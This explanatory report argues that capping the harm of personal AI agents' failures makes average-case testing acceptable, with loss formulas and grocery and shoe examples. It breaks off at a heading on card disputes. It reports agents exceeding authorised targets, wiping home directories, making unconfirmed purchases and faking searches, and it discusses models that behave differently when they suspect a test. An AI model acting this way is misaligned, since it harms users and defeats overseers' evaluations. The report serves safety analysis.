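# Bounded harm as a reason to accept average-case testing of personal AI agents

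## The argument for testing on realistic usage, and its terms

A personal AI agent, or personal agent, is an AI system that acts for one user, such as by buying, writing, filing or paying, with access to that user's accounts. Unlike a chatbot, it can send an email as well as draft it. The AI company Anthropic opened a beta programme for a computer-using agent in 2024, and other firms followed. However, Fortune (2026) still described the idea as outside the mainstream when OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

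OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety document for an early agent that worked through a web browser, gives the example of a user who asks the agent to buy a pair of shoes and receives the wrong pair. A user might want one of two kinds of assurance before delegating such a purchase. Average-case assurance is confidence based on the agent's failure rate in a realistic-usage test. In such a test, a tester runs the agent on tasks that resemble what users actually ask for, in the proportions in which they ask, and counts the failures. A worst-case guarantee is the much stronger assurance that the agent will not fail seriously on any input, including rare or hostile ones. Under that guarantee, no shop page could lead the agent to order four hundred pairs.

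Before releasing Operator, OpenAI tested it with the safeguards off on 100 prompts resembling the tasks it expected from users, such as purchases and email management. Operator made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe: an email to the wrong recipient, two bulk removals of email labels, a wrongly dated reminder to take medication, and a wrong item in a food order. An agent with a 13% failure rate could be mildly annoying or dangerous, depending on how much harm its failures do, and the case for relying on average-case assurance is an argument about that harm.

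### The argument in premises

1. The agent's failure rate in a realistic-usage test is close to its failure rate on the user's own tasks.
2. No single failure, and no likely accumulation of failures, costs more than a stated tolerable amount. This is the condition of bounded harm.
3. Harm stays within that amount because somebody notices the failure in time, and then the user can undo it, or an insurer or a liable party pays for it.
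4. If harm is bounded, failures too rare to turn up in the test add little to the expected loss.
5. The expected loss is smaller than what the user gains by delegating.
6. Therefore the user can reasonably delegate on average-case assurance, without a worst-case guarantee.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step, as an example shows. Suppose the test misses a kind of failure that occurs in one task in a thousand, and the user gives the agent 200 tasks a year. If no failure can cost more than $80, the missed kind adds at most $16 a year to the expected loss. If it can empty a $50,000 savings account, it adds up to $10,000 a year, even though the test is the same. A larger sample would miss fewer kinds of failure, but no sample would catch them all, so the cap on losses has to come from something other than the test.

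The premise about failure rates is also weak when an attacker writes text for the agent to read. The attacker does not draw that text from ordinary usage, so a failure rate measured on ordinary usage is a poor guide to how often the agent will fail.

### What a failure costs after recovery

Let L be the gross loss from one failure, d the chance that somebody notices in time, and r the share of the loss that the user then recovers. On average the user gets back d·r·L, which leaves a net loss of L(1 − d·r). If the user sets N tasks a year and the agent fails on a fraction p of them, the expected yearly loss is

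N·p·L(1 − d·r).

"In time" means within the detection window, the period in which somebody must notice the failure for a return, dispute, claim or undo to work. The window differs by remedy, so a failure can be too old to undo but recent enough to claim for.

If an agent makes 200 purchases a year, with a failure rate of 2% and a gross loss of $80 per failure, the user suffers four failures and loses $320 before any recovery. These figures are invented to illustrate how d and r interact.

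| Chance of noticing in time (d) | Share then recovered (r) | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | $320.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | $46.40 |
| 0.9 | 1 | $32.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | $304.80 |
| 0.05 | 1 | $304.00 |

Reversal, insurance and liability all depend on detection, since a user who doesn't notice a failure can't undo it or file a claim. Detection sets d, and the other three determine r, which is multiplied by d. Moving from a 95% refund to a full one therefore saves each user $14.40 a year when users notice nine failures in ten, but only 80 cents when they notice one in twenty.

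Someone other than the user can notice a failure, and this raises d just as well. For example, a stranger who receives a misdirected email may write back. Liability can also lower p, if the prospect of paying makes a provider more careful. But a provider has little to fear from failures that nobody discovers, so this effect depends on detection too.

The remedies also differ. A failure is reversible if the user can restore the earlier state, and compensable if the user cannot but somebody can make good the loss. Operator's five worse errors include some of each kind and a few that are neither. The customer will probably notice the wrong food at the door, and a refund covers most of the harm. The sender of a misdirected email may notice within a minute, but that helps little because nobody can make the recipient forget what it said. A mail provider that keeps a change log could restore the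 stripped labels, but the owner might not miss them for months. The medication reminder error is the worst of the five, because a user who relies on the reminder has no reason to suspect it and money does little to make up for a missed dose.

Using single averages for L and d can understate the net loss when users tend to miss the costlier failures. Suppose half of an agent's failures cost $10 and users always notice them, while the other half cost $150 and users never notice them. The averages are $80 and 0.5, so with full refunds the formula gives a net loss of $40 per failure, but the true figure is $75. Applying the formula to each kind of failure separately and adding up the results avoids this error.

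### Christiano's low-stakes argument

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had led OpenAI's language model alignment team, worked out the theoretical version of the argument in an April 2021 essay, "Low-stakes alignment". Alignment here means getting an AI system to try to do what people want. Christiano was writing about AI in general, and he aimed to isolate a research problem, not to justify releasing products. He calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, and care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

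The formal version takes a sequence of T decisions. Let Uₜ(y) be the expected utility if the system gives output y at step t and behaves as an aligned system would at every later step. Let ρ be the largest difference that the choice of output can make to Uₜ, and let k be the latency, the number of steps before developers can train on the result of a decision. The product ρk is then the loss of utility that can build up before a correction arrives. Christiano's goal is a total utility within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned system would achieve, where O(...) means "up to a constant factor". The average shortfall permitted per decision therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows. Ignoring the constant factor, the total permitted shortfall is 10ρk over 100 decisions, or a tenth of ρk per decision, and 100ρk over 10,000 decisions, or a hundredth of ρk per decision.

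The square root comes from online learning, the branch of machine learning theory that studies learners who make repeated decisions and adjust after seeing each result. Regret is the gap between the learner's total score and that of the best comparable strategy in hindsight. When the losses are convex, meaning roughly that the error surface is a single bowl, stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, keeps regret below a multiple of √T.

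To connect this with harm, Christiano starts from the run of an aligned system and swaps in the real system's decisions one at a time. The loss from the swap at step t is the difference in Uₜ between the aligned output and the real one, which is never more than ρ. These losses add up exactly to the total gap between the two runs. Long-run harm can therefore be treated as a sum of small losses, which online learning keeps down. Unfamiliar inputs then matter much less. The system does badly on them for a while and developers retrain it on what happened, but the harm in the meantime is small because each decision can do only a little.

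Christiano acknowledged that neural networks do not have convex losses, and offered a heuristic defence rather than a proof. He argued that poor optimisation would hold back aligned and misaligned models alike, and that the experiments he knew of broadly fitted the theory.

For personal agents, the more important assumption is that the training signal tracks the real utility of each decision, because retraining removes only the errors that somebody scores as errors. Christiano was explicit that the low-stakes assumption was meant to remove every difficulty except finding a good objective. The essay also describes a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. AI systems still do enormous damage there because people cannot understand the steps. A small ρ therefore limits L but does not affect d.

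Even a trivial decision can be hard to score, as an example from Christiano's interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan shows. Suppose an AI system sends an email to a friend. The user can rate the email immediately, after reading the friend's reply, or three years later, when they can ask whether the system's choices helped build a lasting friendship. A quick rating misses facts that a system that has sent a hundred billion emails might know better than the user. A late rating benefits from hindsight but gives the system more room to manipulate whatever the user bases the rating on.

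A model in continual training also differs from an agent whose failure rate stays fixed. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) covers both cases with a regret of O(ρk√T + ρε′T), where ε′ is the fraction of errors that remain after training. The ρε′T term grows in proportion to the number of tasks, as N·p·L does. If an agent keeps failing on 2% of purchases, its user loses ten times as much on ten times as many purchases. Refunds and undo buttons must limit that user's losses, as retraining does in Christiano's theorem.

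### Objections to assuming low stakes

Some readers of the essay questioned Christiano's assumption of low stakes, and one suggested that assuming the AI system is trying to maximise the true reward would be just as clean. Christiano answered that this phrase has no clear meaning when several ways of extending the reward to new situations all look reasonable. Low stakes, by contrast, is a fact about the environment. Christiano told Filan that assumptions about the algorithm are riskier, because researchers end up pushing most of the difficulty into the part they have assumed will work. The point carries over well to shopping, where a user can check that a payment card has a $200 limit but not that an agent means well.

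The same reader suspected that the assumption tacitly includes protection against an AI system that tampers with its own reward, and Christiano asked whether a developer could exploit it unfairly. He answered that the assumption describes the problem a developer faces and does not excuse a developer whose own algorithm then creates high stakes. He conceded that the definition of U depends on the training procedure, which leaves some room for cheating.

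Another commenter asked whether fixing the stakes at a low level might favour training methods that raise them in practice. Something like this seems likely with personal agents even if nobody intends it. A user whose agent has handled fifty shoe orders well is more willing to give it their bank login, but the evidence that justified letting it order shoes doesn't show that it is safe to give it access to a bank account.

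Another objection was that regret compares a model with the best model that training could have found, whereas a user wants to know how the agent compares with whoever would otherwise do the job. This seems right, so the premise about gains from delegating needs separate support.

The research notes *low vs high stakes alignment* raise a puzzle that no commenter's reply resolves. A large harm might require 100 preconditions, each harmless by itself, and an agent could satisfy them one at a time without making a single seriously harmful decision. The notes consider counting each precondition as a harm in advance, or classing the whole thing as a high-stakes failure, but settle on neither. A personal agent might, for example, give a birth date to one website, an old address to another and a mother's maiden name to a third. The definition of bounded harm excludes such cases by requiring "no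 likely accumulation", but a test that scores tasks one by one will not find them.

### Why people accept the argument, and who disputes it

The simplest reason to accept average-case assurance is that nobody can provide worst-case assurance. In principle, one could run the agent on every possible state of its environment before each episode and train it against each catastrophe found, a procedure that *low vs high stakes alignment* credits to Christiano. But this takes exponential time, and even a chess-playing agent has too many states to check. Adversarial training is the feasible approximation. A second system searches for inputs on which the agent behaves catastrophically, but the search fails if that system cannot construct the input that triggers the behavior.

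People trust human assistants on similar terms. An employer checks references, watches the first few weeks and sets a limit on the company card, but has no proof that the assistant will never do something terrible. Christiano told Filan that comparing misaligned AI to a bad employee "is not that bad". The one large difference, he said, is that it would be as if there were ten bad employees for every human being. The number of personal agents matters because of correlated failure, in which one fault harms many users at once because they run the same model or software, whereas a careless human assistant harms one household at a time.

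The most careful published defence comes from Buhl and colleagues, a team centred on the UK government's AI Security Institute. They sketch an argument that a company could use a slightly superhuman AI system for its own research even though the system errs in some fraction ε of cases. They treat each error as the worst act available to a hostile system, estimate how many such acts it would take to sabotage a piece of research, and argue that a system with error rate ε could not commit that many before the next reset. Their agent works in an offline datacentre, whereas a personal agent has access to the open web and the user's passwords, so the same reasoning would need a much tighter limit on what each act can do. Buhl and colleagues say that their argument fails in high-stakes settings, and that with the techniques of May 2025 it was not yet strong even in low-stakes ones.

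OpenAI tests its models in roughly the way this argument recommends. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the final reply, and labelled the results automatically. Among other rates, it forecast that 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would break its harassment policy. When OpenAI simulated an older model in the same way, the simulated rates differed from that model's real rates by a median factor of 1.2. This is a good example of testing on realistic usage, though it measured text that broke policy rather than mistakes in carrying out tasks.

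OpenAI told users that they could delegate to GPT-6 Astra with greater confidence, partly because it never went beyond its authorised target in a new test built around difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its production safeguards, had gone beyond its target 48% of the time.

A zero in a test of that kind is good evidence about common failures, but rare ones are harder to detect. In August 2026 The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6, running with full access to users' computers, had wiped the home directory in a handful of cases. OpenAI called the fault extremely rare. Two developers had complained that they could not recover their files, so in their cases p was tiny, r was zero, and L was the loss of what they had kept on the disk.

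Cases like these are why Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, object to average success rates, which count a formatting slip the same as a deleted database. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general-assistant and customer-service tasks. Their safety score is one minus p times L, where p is the chance of a rule violation and L is its expected severity, with no term for recovery. They keep this score out of their overall reliability average because an agent that is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic 1% of the time would average out well. The newest models broke fewer rules, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common. One weakness is that the severity scale assigns 1 to anything "high", so a large mistaken refund and a ruinous one can score the same,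 and the scale cannot be used to test whether real losses are bounded.

Rabanser and colleagues accept part of the case for average performance. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks may be a useful assistant where a person reviews the output before it takes effect, but unacceptable where it acts alone. In the formula, the reviewer raises d when recovery is easiest.

The deepest theoretical objection comes from Plaut, Zhu and Russell in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024). They point out that most regret guarantees assume every mistake is recoverable, and that the algorithms behind them essentially learn by trying everything. When some mistakes are irreparable, the agent has to get through every round, and its chance of doing so is the product of its chances in each round. An agent that avoids disaster on 99.9% of tasks has about a 37% chance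 of surviving a thousand of them. Plaut and colleagues prove that when mistakes can be irreparable, an algorithm in general either consults a mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of acting is learnable in the ordinary sense, the agent can ask for help less and less often while its regret also falls towards zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) builds on the same idea, with an agent that acts on its own in situations close to ones it has already asked about and asks for help in the rest.

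For a personal agent, the mentor is the user, and the request for help is a confirmation prompt. OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%, and in its later tests of confirmation behaviour, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 on financial transactions and 0.93 on the general category. But Rabanser and colleagues cite an unauthorised purchase that Operator made without the user's confirmation. When the agent fails to ask, the user's protection depends on how much harm that one action can do and how much of it the user can undo.

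## Ordering groceries: what a test on realistic usage can show

Suppose an agent places 200 grocery orders a year for one household. Before releasing it, the developer tested it on 3,000 realistic orders and found no serious failures. A serious failure here is an order that loses all the money the agent can reach, so a forgotten item doesn't count. Suppose also that the household never gets any lost money back, so the net loss equals the gross loss.

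### What 3,000 clean orders show

A clean test of 3,000 orders can rule out a high rate of serious failures, because an agent with a high rate would be very unlikely to complete them all without one. It doesn't show that the rate is zero, since an agent that fails seriously on one order in 10,000 would still pass about 74% of the time.

If the agent fails on a fraction p of orders, and the orders are independent, the chance that n orders all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians reject a value of p if it would make the observed result less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure, and statisticians call it the rule of three. For 3,000 orders without a failure, the bound is about 0.1%.

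The 95% means that an agent with a true failure rate of 0.1% or more would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It doesn't strictly follow that this particular agent has a 95% chance of having a failure rate below 0.1%, although someone who began by treating every failure rate as equally likely would get almost the same number.

If the household's card has a spending cap of $500 per order, the test supports an expected loss of at most 200 × 0.001 × $500 = $100 a year. One serious failure among the 3,000 orders would have raised the bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, and the limit on expected yearly loss to about $158.

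If the agent can reach $50,000 of savings, the same clean test supports only a bound of $10,000 a year on the average loss. (The figure is closer to $9,070 because the savings can be lost only once.) The loss would also be uneven. At a failure rate of 0.1%, about 18% of such households would lose their savings within a year and the rest would lose nothing.

### Why a spending cap does more than further testing

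To get back to $100 a year with $50,000 exposed, the developer would need 300,000 clean trials. In general, if N is the number of tasks a year, L the loss from a serious failure and B the yearly loss that the user will tolerate, the test needs

n ≥ 3NL/B.

For this household, that means six clean trials for every dollar the agent can reach, or 300,000 in total. The household's own orders would take 1,500 years to supply that many. A provider with a million similar customers handles that many orders in less than a day, but these would be live orders, each placed by an agent that can reach $50,000, and an order counts as clean only if somebody would have noticed a failure.

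The household can reduce L from $50,000 to $500 in its card settings, which lowers the bound as much as running 297,000 extra trials. The card limit also caps the loss even if the test didn't resemble real use, in which case the 3/n bound would not hold.

A $500 cap per order is not enough by itself, because an agent that failed on all 200 orders in a year could lose $100,000. A monthly limit of $1,200 would reduce the most it could lose in a year to $14,400, and the household would presumably stop using the agent after the first bad month. The card issuer or the shop has to enforce both limits, because an agent that ignores its instructions would also ignore a limit written in them.

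Spending caps also don't limit harm that isn't financial. A $5 box of cereal containing peanuts could put an allergic child in hospital, and the $500 cap doesn't bound L for that failure. The household needs somebody to read the labels, or a far larger test aimed at that one mistake.

### Operational profiles and very low failure rates

Software engineers worked on this kind of testing long before AI agents existed. John Musa of AT&T Bell Laboratories set out the standard method in "Operational Profiles in Software-Reliability Engineering" (1993). An operational profile lists the things users do with a system and the probability of each. Musa built the list by starting with types of customer and working down to individual operations. Testers draw test cases according to those probabilities, so the failure rate in testing estimates the failure rate in use. A grocery profile might consist of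 70% repeat orders, 20% shopping for recipes, 9% one-off requests and 1% catering for parties.

In their 1993 paper "Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems", Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked how anybody could show that flight software fails less than once in a billion hours. If you know nothing else about a system, and it has run for some time without failing, they concluded that it has roughly an even chance of running that long again. Collecting evidence for a billion hours therefore takes about a billion hours, or more than 100,000 years. By the same reasoning, the grocery agent has an even chance of completing another 3,000 orders without failing, and about a 94% chance of completing this household's next 200.

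Ricky Butler and George Finelli reached a similar result in "The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software". To show a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, testers would have to run 10,000 copies of the software side by side for more than a century. They also considered avoiding this by writing several versions of the program and multiplying their failure rates together, but that is valid only if the versions fail independently, and confirming independence takes as much testing as before. The same problem arises if a developer adds a second AI model to check each grocery order. Two failure rates of one in a thousand combine to one in a million only if the two models fail independently.

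Neither result is much of a problem for the grocery agent, because with a $500 cap the household needs a failure rate of one in a thousand rather than one in a billion. The best argument for bounding harm before testing is that a low L brings the required failure rate within the range that a test can measure.

### Tasks that don't match the user's

The bound applies to the mix of orders in the test, and a given user's mix may be different. If 1% of the test orders were party catering, the developer saw only about 30 of them, and the rule of three gives a bound of 3/30, or 10%, for catering orders. An office manager who uses the agent only for catering could lose up to $10,000 a year even with the $500 cap, although the same clean test supports a bound of $100 for the average household.

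Success rates differ widely between kinds of request. In *RealWorldShop* (2026), a benchmark for conversational shopping agents, one set-up succeeded on 91% of requests for a single, explicitly described item but on 76% of requests that combined several aims.

OpenAI's practice of rerunning past ChatGPT conversations with a new model is the nearest thing to an operational profile for a widely used AI model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues test how well it forecasts a new model's safety in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They sample the conversations uniformly, so common requests appear about as often as users make them. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate OpenAI later measured in real use.

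The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. It was for how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast rate was 1.7 times per 100,000 turns, and the observed rate was 35.2. If the household's $100 figure were too low by the same factor, the correct figure would be $2,100.

Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, rather than to changes in what users asked for. They estimated that with a perfect simulation the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. If grocery tests behave similarly, a developer should worry more about whether its simulated shop runs out of stock, changes prices and times out as a real shop does than about whether its sample customers are typical.

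### Updates to the model, the prompts and the shop

The 3,000 clean orders are evidence about one version of the agent. Strictly, the count goes back to zero when the developer changes the agent, even if the model stays the same. Herrera, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Build, Judge, Optimize*, compared two sets of prompts for a grocery assistant at the delivery company DoorDash, without retraining the models. The assistant passed 79.0% of the shopping checks with one set and 85.0% with the other.

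Failure rates can also drift between releases. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next, though changes to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) may explain part of this. The shop can also redesign its checkout page without notice, which could change the agent's failure rate.

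Developers need not discard all the old evidence after every small change, since most updates are meant to be improvements and probably are. But OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that the evidence behind confidence in one generation of models may not be sufficient for the next. The practical answer is to rerun the test for each release. This is much easier with 3,000 simulated orders than with 300,000, which is another reason to keep L small.

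### Failures that the grader misses

A person or a program has to grade the 3,000 orders, and may miss some failures. If the grader catches a serious failure with probability s, the chance of a clean report is (1 − ps)ⁿ and the bound becomes 3/(ns). If the grader catches half of the serious failures, the household's bound doubles to $200. If the grader never catches a certain kind of failure, s is zero for that kind, and the test puts no limit on how often it happens, however many orders the developer runs.

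Herrera and colleagues used an AI grader and raised its agreement with human reviewers from 84.1% to 91.4% by tuning its instructions. That is good enough for improving the assistant, which was their purpose, but high agreement does not guarantee a high s. When serious failures are rare, a grader that passes every order will agree with human reviewers almost all of the time and still have an s of zero.

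The DoorDash grader uses the log of the assistant's actions and the final state of the cart. It checks for errors such as missing items, wrong quantities and duplicates, but it doesn't check the delivery address and can't check what the driver leaves at the door. A missed dietary preference loses 4 points out of 100, whereas a missing item fails the whole order. For a household with an allergy, the missed preference should carry the heavier penalty, though a separate safety check does cover food safety.

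Developers can measure s by planting known failures in the logs and counting how many the grader finds, but this works only for the kinds of failure they thought to plant.

### Models that suspect a test

All of this assumes that the agent behaves in the test as it would in real use, but models now often work out that they are being tested. A second model might catch this by reading the agent's reasoning, though the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models are losing some of the traits such monitoring relies on.

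A model's failure to mention that it is being tested is weak evidence that it hasn't noticed. *Evaluation Awareness*, a think-tank brief from IAPS, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic has acknowledged its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

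Some evidence suggests that models behave better when they suspect a test, which would make the clean result too favourable. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the share barely moved, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results very tentative, and they come from one obviously artificial task. But OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety lab, had found an effect in the same direction a year earlier. According to The Decoder, models in that study took more covert actions when the researchers removed signs of test awareness from the models' reasoning, and fewer when they added them.

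A test can also make models look worse than they are in real use. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to figures in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Mentions of being tested appeared in 57.0–83.7% of test cases and 4.6–23.5% of real ones.

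The model's success seems to have depended on what it guessed the test was for. It succeeded 61.3% of the time when it correctly guessed that it should respect warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, which would be a reason to ignore an unexpected warning. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they matched test cases to real ones only approximately.

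So a developer can't correct for test awareness by adding a fixed safety margin, because it is unknown whether the test overstates or understates real failures. If real failures were k times as common as failures in the test, the bound would be 3k/n. With the ratio of about five that peralice found for Fable 5.2, the household's bound would be nearly $490 a year. That ratio comes from shortcuts in a contrived task, so the result gives a sense of scale and is not a forecast for groceries. A household could live with losing $490, but not five times $10,000.

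The best remedy so far is to build the test from real usage. Williams and colleagues asked a model to classify logs as real use or tests. It labelled between 98.9% and 100% of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.12% of the simulated conversations. It mislabelled about the same share of real conversations, 5.38%, as tests.

Agents are harder to simulate than chat because a tester has to fake the replies of every tool the agent uses. In a trial with OpenAI's own coding sessions, a second model wrote the fake replies, and a detector tried to pick the real session from a pair. When the second model had little information, the simulated sessions fooled the detector only 11.6% of the time. When it had the original session, a snapshot of the files, a database of past tool replies and read-only network access, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A grocery developer could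 do something similar with recorded orders and a saved copy of the shop's catalogue. OpenAI warns that better models will notice smaller inconsistencies, so the imitation has to keep improving.

### Consistency over repeated tries

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails occasionally on every task or always on a few. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models several times on each of 544 questions that are easy for people, written in groups of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to answer all four variants correctly on every try, their average fell to 85.8%. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which could matter for agents that shop by looking at screenshots.

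These percentages are not estimates for grocery orders, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and each question needs a single answer rather than a series of actions. But the gap between the two scores shows that a model that can do a task may still fail on another attempt or when the wording changes.

For households that send nearly the same list every week, it matters a good deal how an agent's errors are distributed. If the agent gets 3% of orders wrong and the errors are spread evenly, each household has one or two bad orders a year. If the agent always gets certain lists wrong, 97% of households have no bad orders and the other 3% have one every week. Visible errors limit the harm in the second case, because the affected households will stop using the agent within a week or two.

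A developer might reach 3,000 trials by running 300 different lists ten times each. If failures tend to cluster by list, though, those trials contain much less information than 3,000 separate lists would. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)c, where m is the number of tries per list and c is the correlation between tries on the same list. With ten tries and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 trials give about as much information as 545 separate lists, and the household's bound rises from $100 to roughly $550. New lists are better than repeated tries for bounding the rate of rare failures, although repeated tries help show how consistent an agent is.

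### How well shopping agents do now

No published shopping benchmark comes close to 3,000 clean orders. DoorDash's assistant, the closest match to the invented household's agent, had an 85.0% pass rate on shopping in 238 logged sessions that Herrera and colleagues had kept out of tuning.

*ComboShoppingBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the Chinese retailer JD.com, tested agents on a harder problem. The agents had to assemble baskets of goods that belong together, such as a group meal or the parts for a computer, within a budget and with the best valid combination of coupons. The benchmark had 291 tasks in a simulated shop. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI has since superseded, did best, fully succeeding on 61.2% of the tasks.

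A household would find the agent better than that figure suggests, because full success required a suitable basket, the right coupons, the right total, a clear explanation and an accurate account of the costs, all in the same task, and a missed coupon costs very little. GPT-5.5 chose suitable goods in 83.8% of tasks, which is close to DoorDash's result. It met the budget in 86.3% of tasks, and since some budgets were ranges, a basket could also fail by being too cheap. More worryingly, its reply left out or misstated a price, a discount or the total in nearly 10% of tasks, so a user who relies on its summary to catch overspending would sometimes be checking against a wrong number.

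The definition of success can change these rates a lot. Li and colleagues accept any basket that meets the request. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) includes a stricter measure that requires the cart to hold exactly the target items and quantities. That measure suits a household that sends a precise list, but the looser one is a better fit for requests like "something for a barbecue".

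Real websites are harder for agents than simulated ones. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that agents complete far fewer tasks on live sites than earlier results had suggested, partly because a live site may block the agent or leave out information it needs. In *EverydayBench* (2026), which covers shopping and other everyday tasks on the live web, the best of 23 agent configurations passed 54.55% of 77 tasks.

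These tests can reveal little about rare disasters, as the rule of three shows. For each test size, the table gives the upper bound on the rate of any kind of failure that never appeared in the test, and what that bound means for a household with 200 orders a year and a $500 cap.

| Test | Tasks | Best pass rate | Bound on an unseen failure | Yearly loss at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herrera and colleagues (shopping checks) | 238 | 85.0% | 1.3% | $1,260 |
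| Li and colleagues | 291 | 61.2% | 1.0% | $1,030 |
| *EverydayBench* | 77 | 54.55% | 3.9% | $3,900 |
| Invented grocery test | 3,000 | – | 0.1% | $100 |

These benchmarks are much more informative about common mistakes, which may well cost a household with a tight spending cap more than serious failures would. DoorDash's assistant failed about 15% of its shopping checks. If the household's orders contained errors at that rate, 30 a year would be faulty. At $5 each, they would cost $150, more than the $100 bound on serious failures. Someone would notice most of the errors when unpacking the bags, in time to ask for a refund.

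## Buying a specified item with a credit card

Suppose a user tells a shopping agent to buy white Nike trainers in size 9 for at most $90, and the agent orders a white Adidas pair for $80. An American Express executive gave a similar example in October, reported in Infobae's *Crean un sistema para frenar compras no autorizadas por humanos* (2026). This is one of the easiest shopping mistakes to catch, because the user specified the brand, colour, size and price and can check what arrives against them.

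The user can ask the shop for a refund or dispute the charge with the card issuer. American Express has also promised to cover some agent errors itself. These options differ in what the user has to prove and who ends up paying.

### Returning the shoes

The simplest remedy is to send the shoes back. The shop refunds the price and gets back a pair it can sell again. The user normally has to show only that they bought the shoes there, that the return period is still open and that nobody has worn them. It doesn't matter whether a person or an agent chose them.

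If an agent buys the wrong item, the user may have to pay the return postage. Mastercard gives the example of an agent that buys the wrong briefs, and says it is working out with its partners whether the retailer, the agent's developer or the user should pay to return them.

Suppose postage costs the user $8, so that r, the share of the loss recovered, is 0.9. Suppose also that the chance d of noticing in time is 0.95. The other 5% might include gifts sent straight to a cousin who is too polite to mention the brand. The net loss is then

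$80 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.9) = $11.60.

An error costs the user $11.60 on average, of which $7.60 is postage and $4 comes from errors that nobody notices in time. At the earlier example's rate of four errors a year, the user loses $46.40 a year, which many people would accept in exchange for not doing the shopping.

Some retailers' terms sound much harsher. Under Target's *Terms & Conditions* (2026, version of 22 March), an agent may use a customer's account only if both the customer and Target have approved it. Target then treats the agent's purchases as authorised by the customer. The customer must review what the agent does and promptly report anything outside its permissions, and Target does not guarantee that the agent will act as intended.

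In *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors*, Thubron takes this to mean that customers must pay even for items they never asked for. But Thubron also cites a Target spokesperson who told Business Insider that the standard return policy still applies to an agent's purchases. A customer who returns the wrong shoes before the deadline therefore gets a refund, even though Target regards the order as the customer's own. The agent might even start the return itself, since customers can give it permission to do so.

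The terms matter more when the customer has missed the return period, but they are not entirely consistent. One passage treats an agent's actions as authorised if they fall within the permissions the customer approved, while a later passage treats every purchase by an authorised agent as authorised. A customer whose agent broke an approved spending limit would want to rely on the narrower wording, and Target says it will consider the permissions in force at the time. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded another revision on 10 June that changed the provisions on disputes, so customers should check the current text.

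Shops may also refund more than they have to. At a Fortune panel in June, Matt Maher of the research firm M7 Innovations said if his agent bought an unwanted blazer from the Gap, he would probably complain to the Gap and expect a refund. He called this "perceptual liability" and thought no terms and conditions would remove it (Kahn, 2026, *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them*).

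### Items the shop won't take back

If the shoes were final sale, the shop owes the user nothing for an ordinary change of mind. With no other remedy, r is zero and the net loss is the full $80. Noticing the error immediately doesn't help, although the user might recover some money by reselling the shoes.

A few final-sale items can raise the average loss considerably. If one wrong purchase in ten is final sale, the average net loss rises from $11.60 to $18.44, and four errors a year cost about $74.

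The agent's provider can reduce this loss by having the agent check the return terms before it pays. According to *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, the provider could treat a purchase as authorised once the most important conditions are met, such as the item being refundable, or it could make the user review the shop's terms every time. Goodwin thinks that a review before each purchase would reduce the risk more but make the product less attractive. A reasonable compromise would be for the agent to ask the user only when the shop won't accept returns.

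### Disputing the charge with the card issuer

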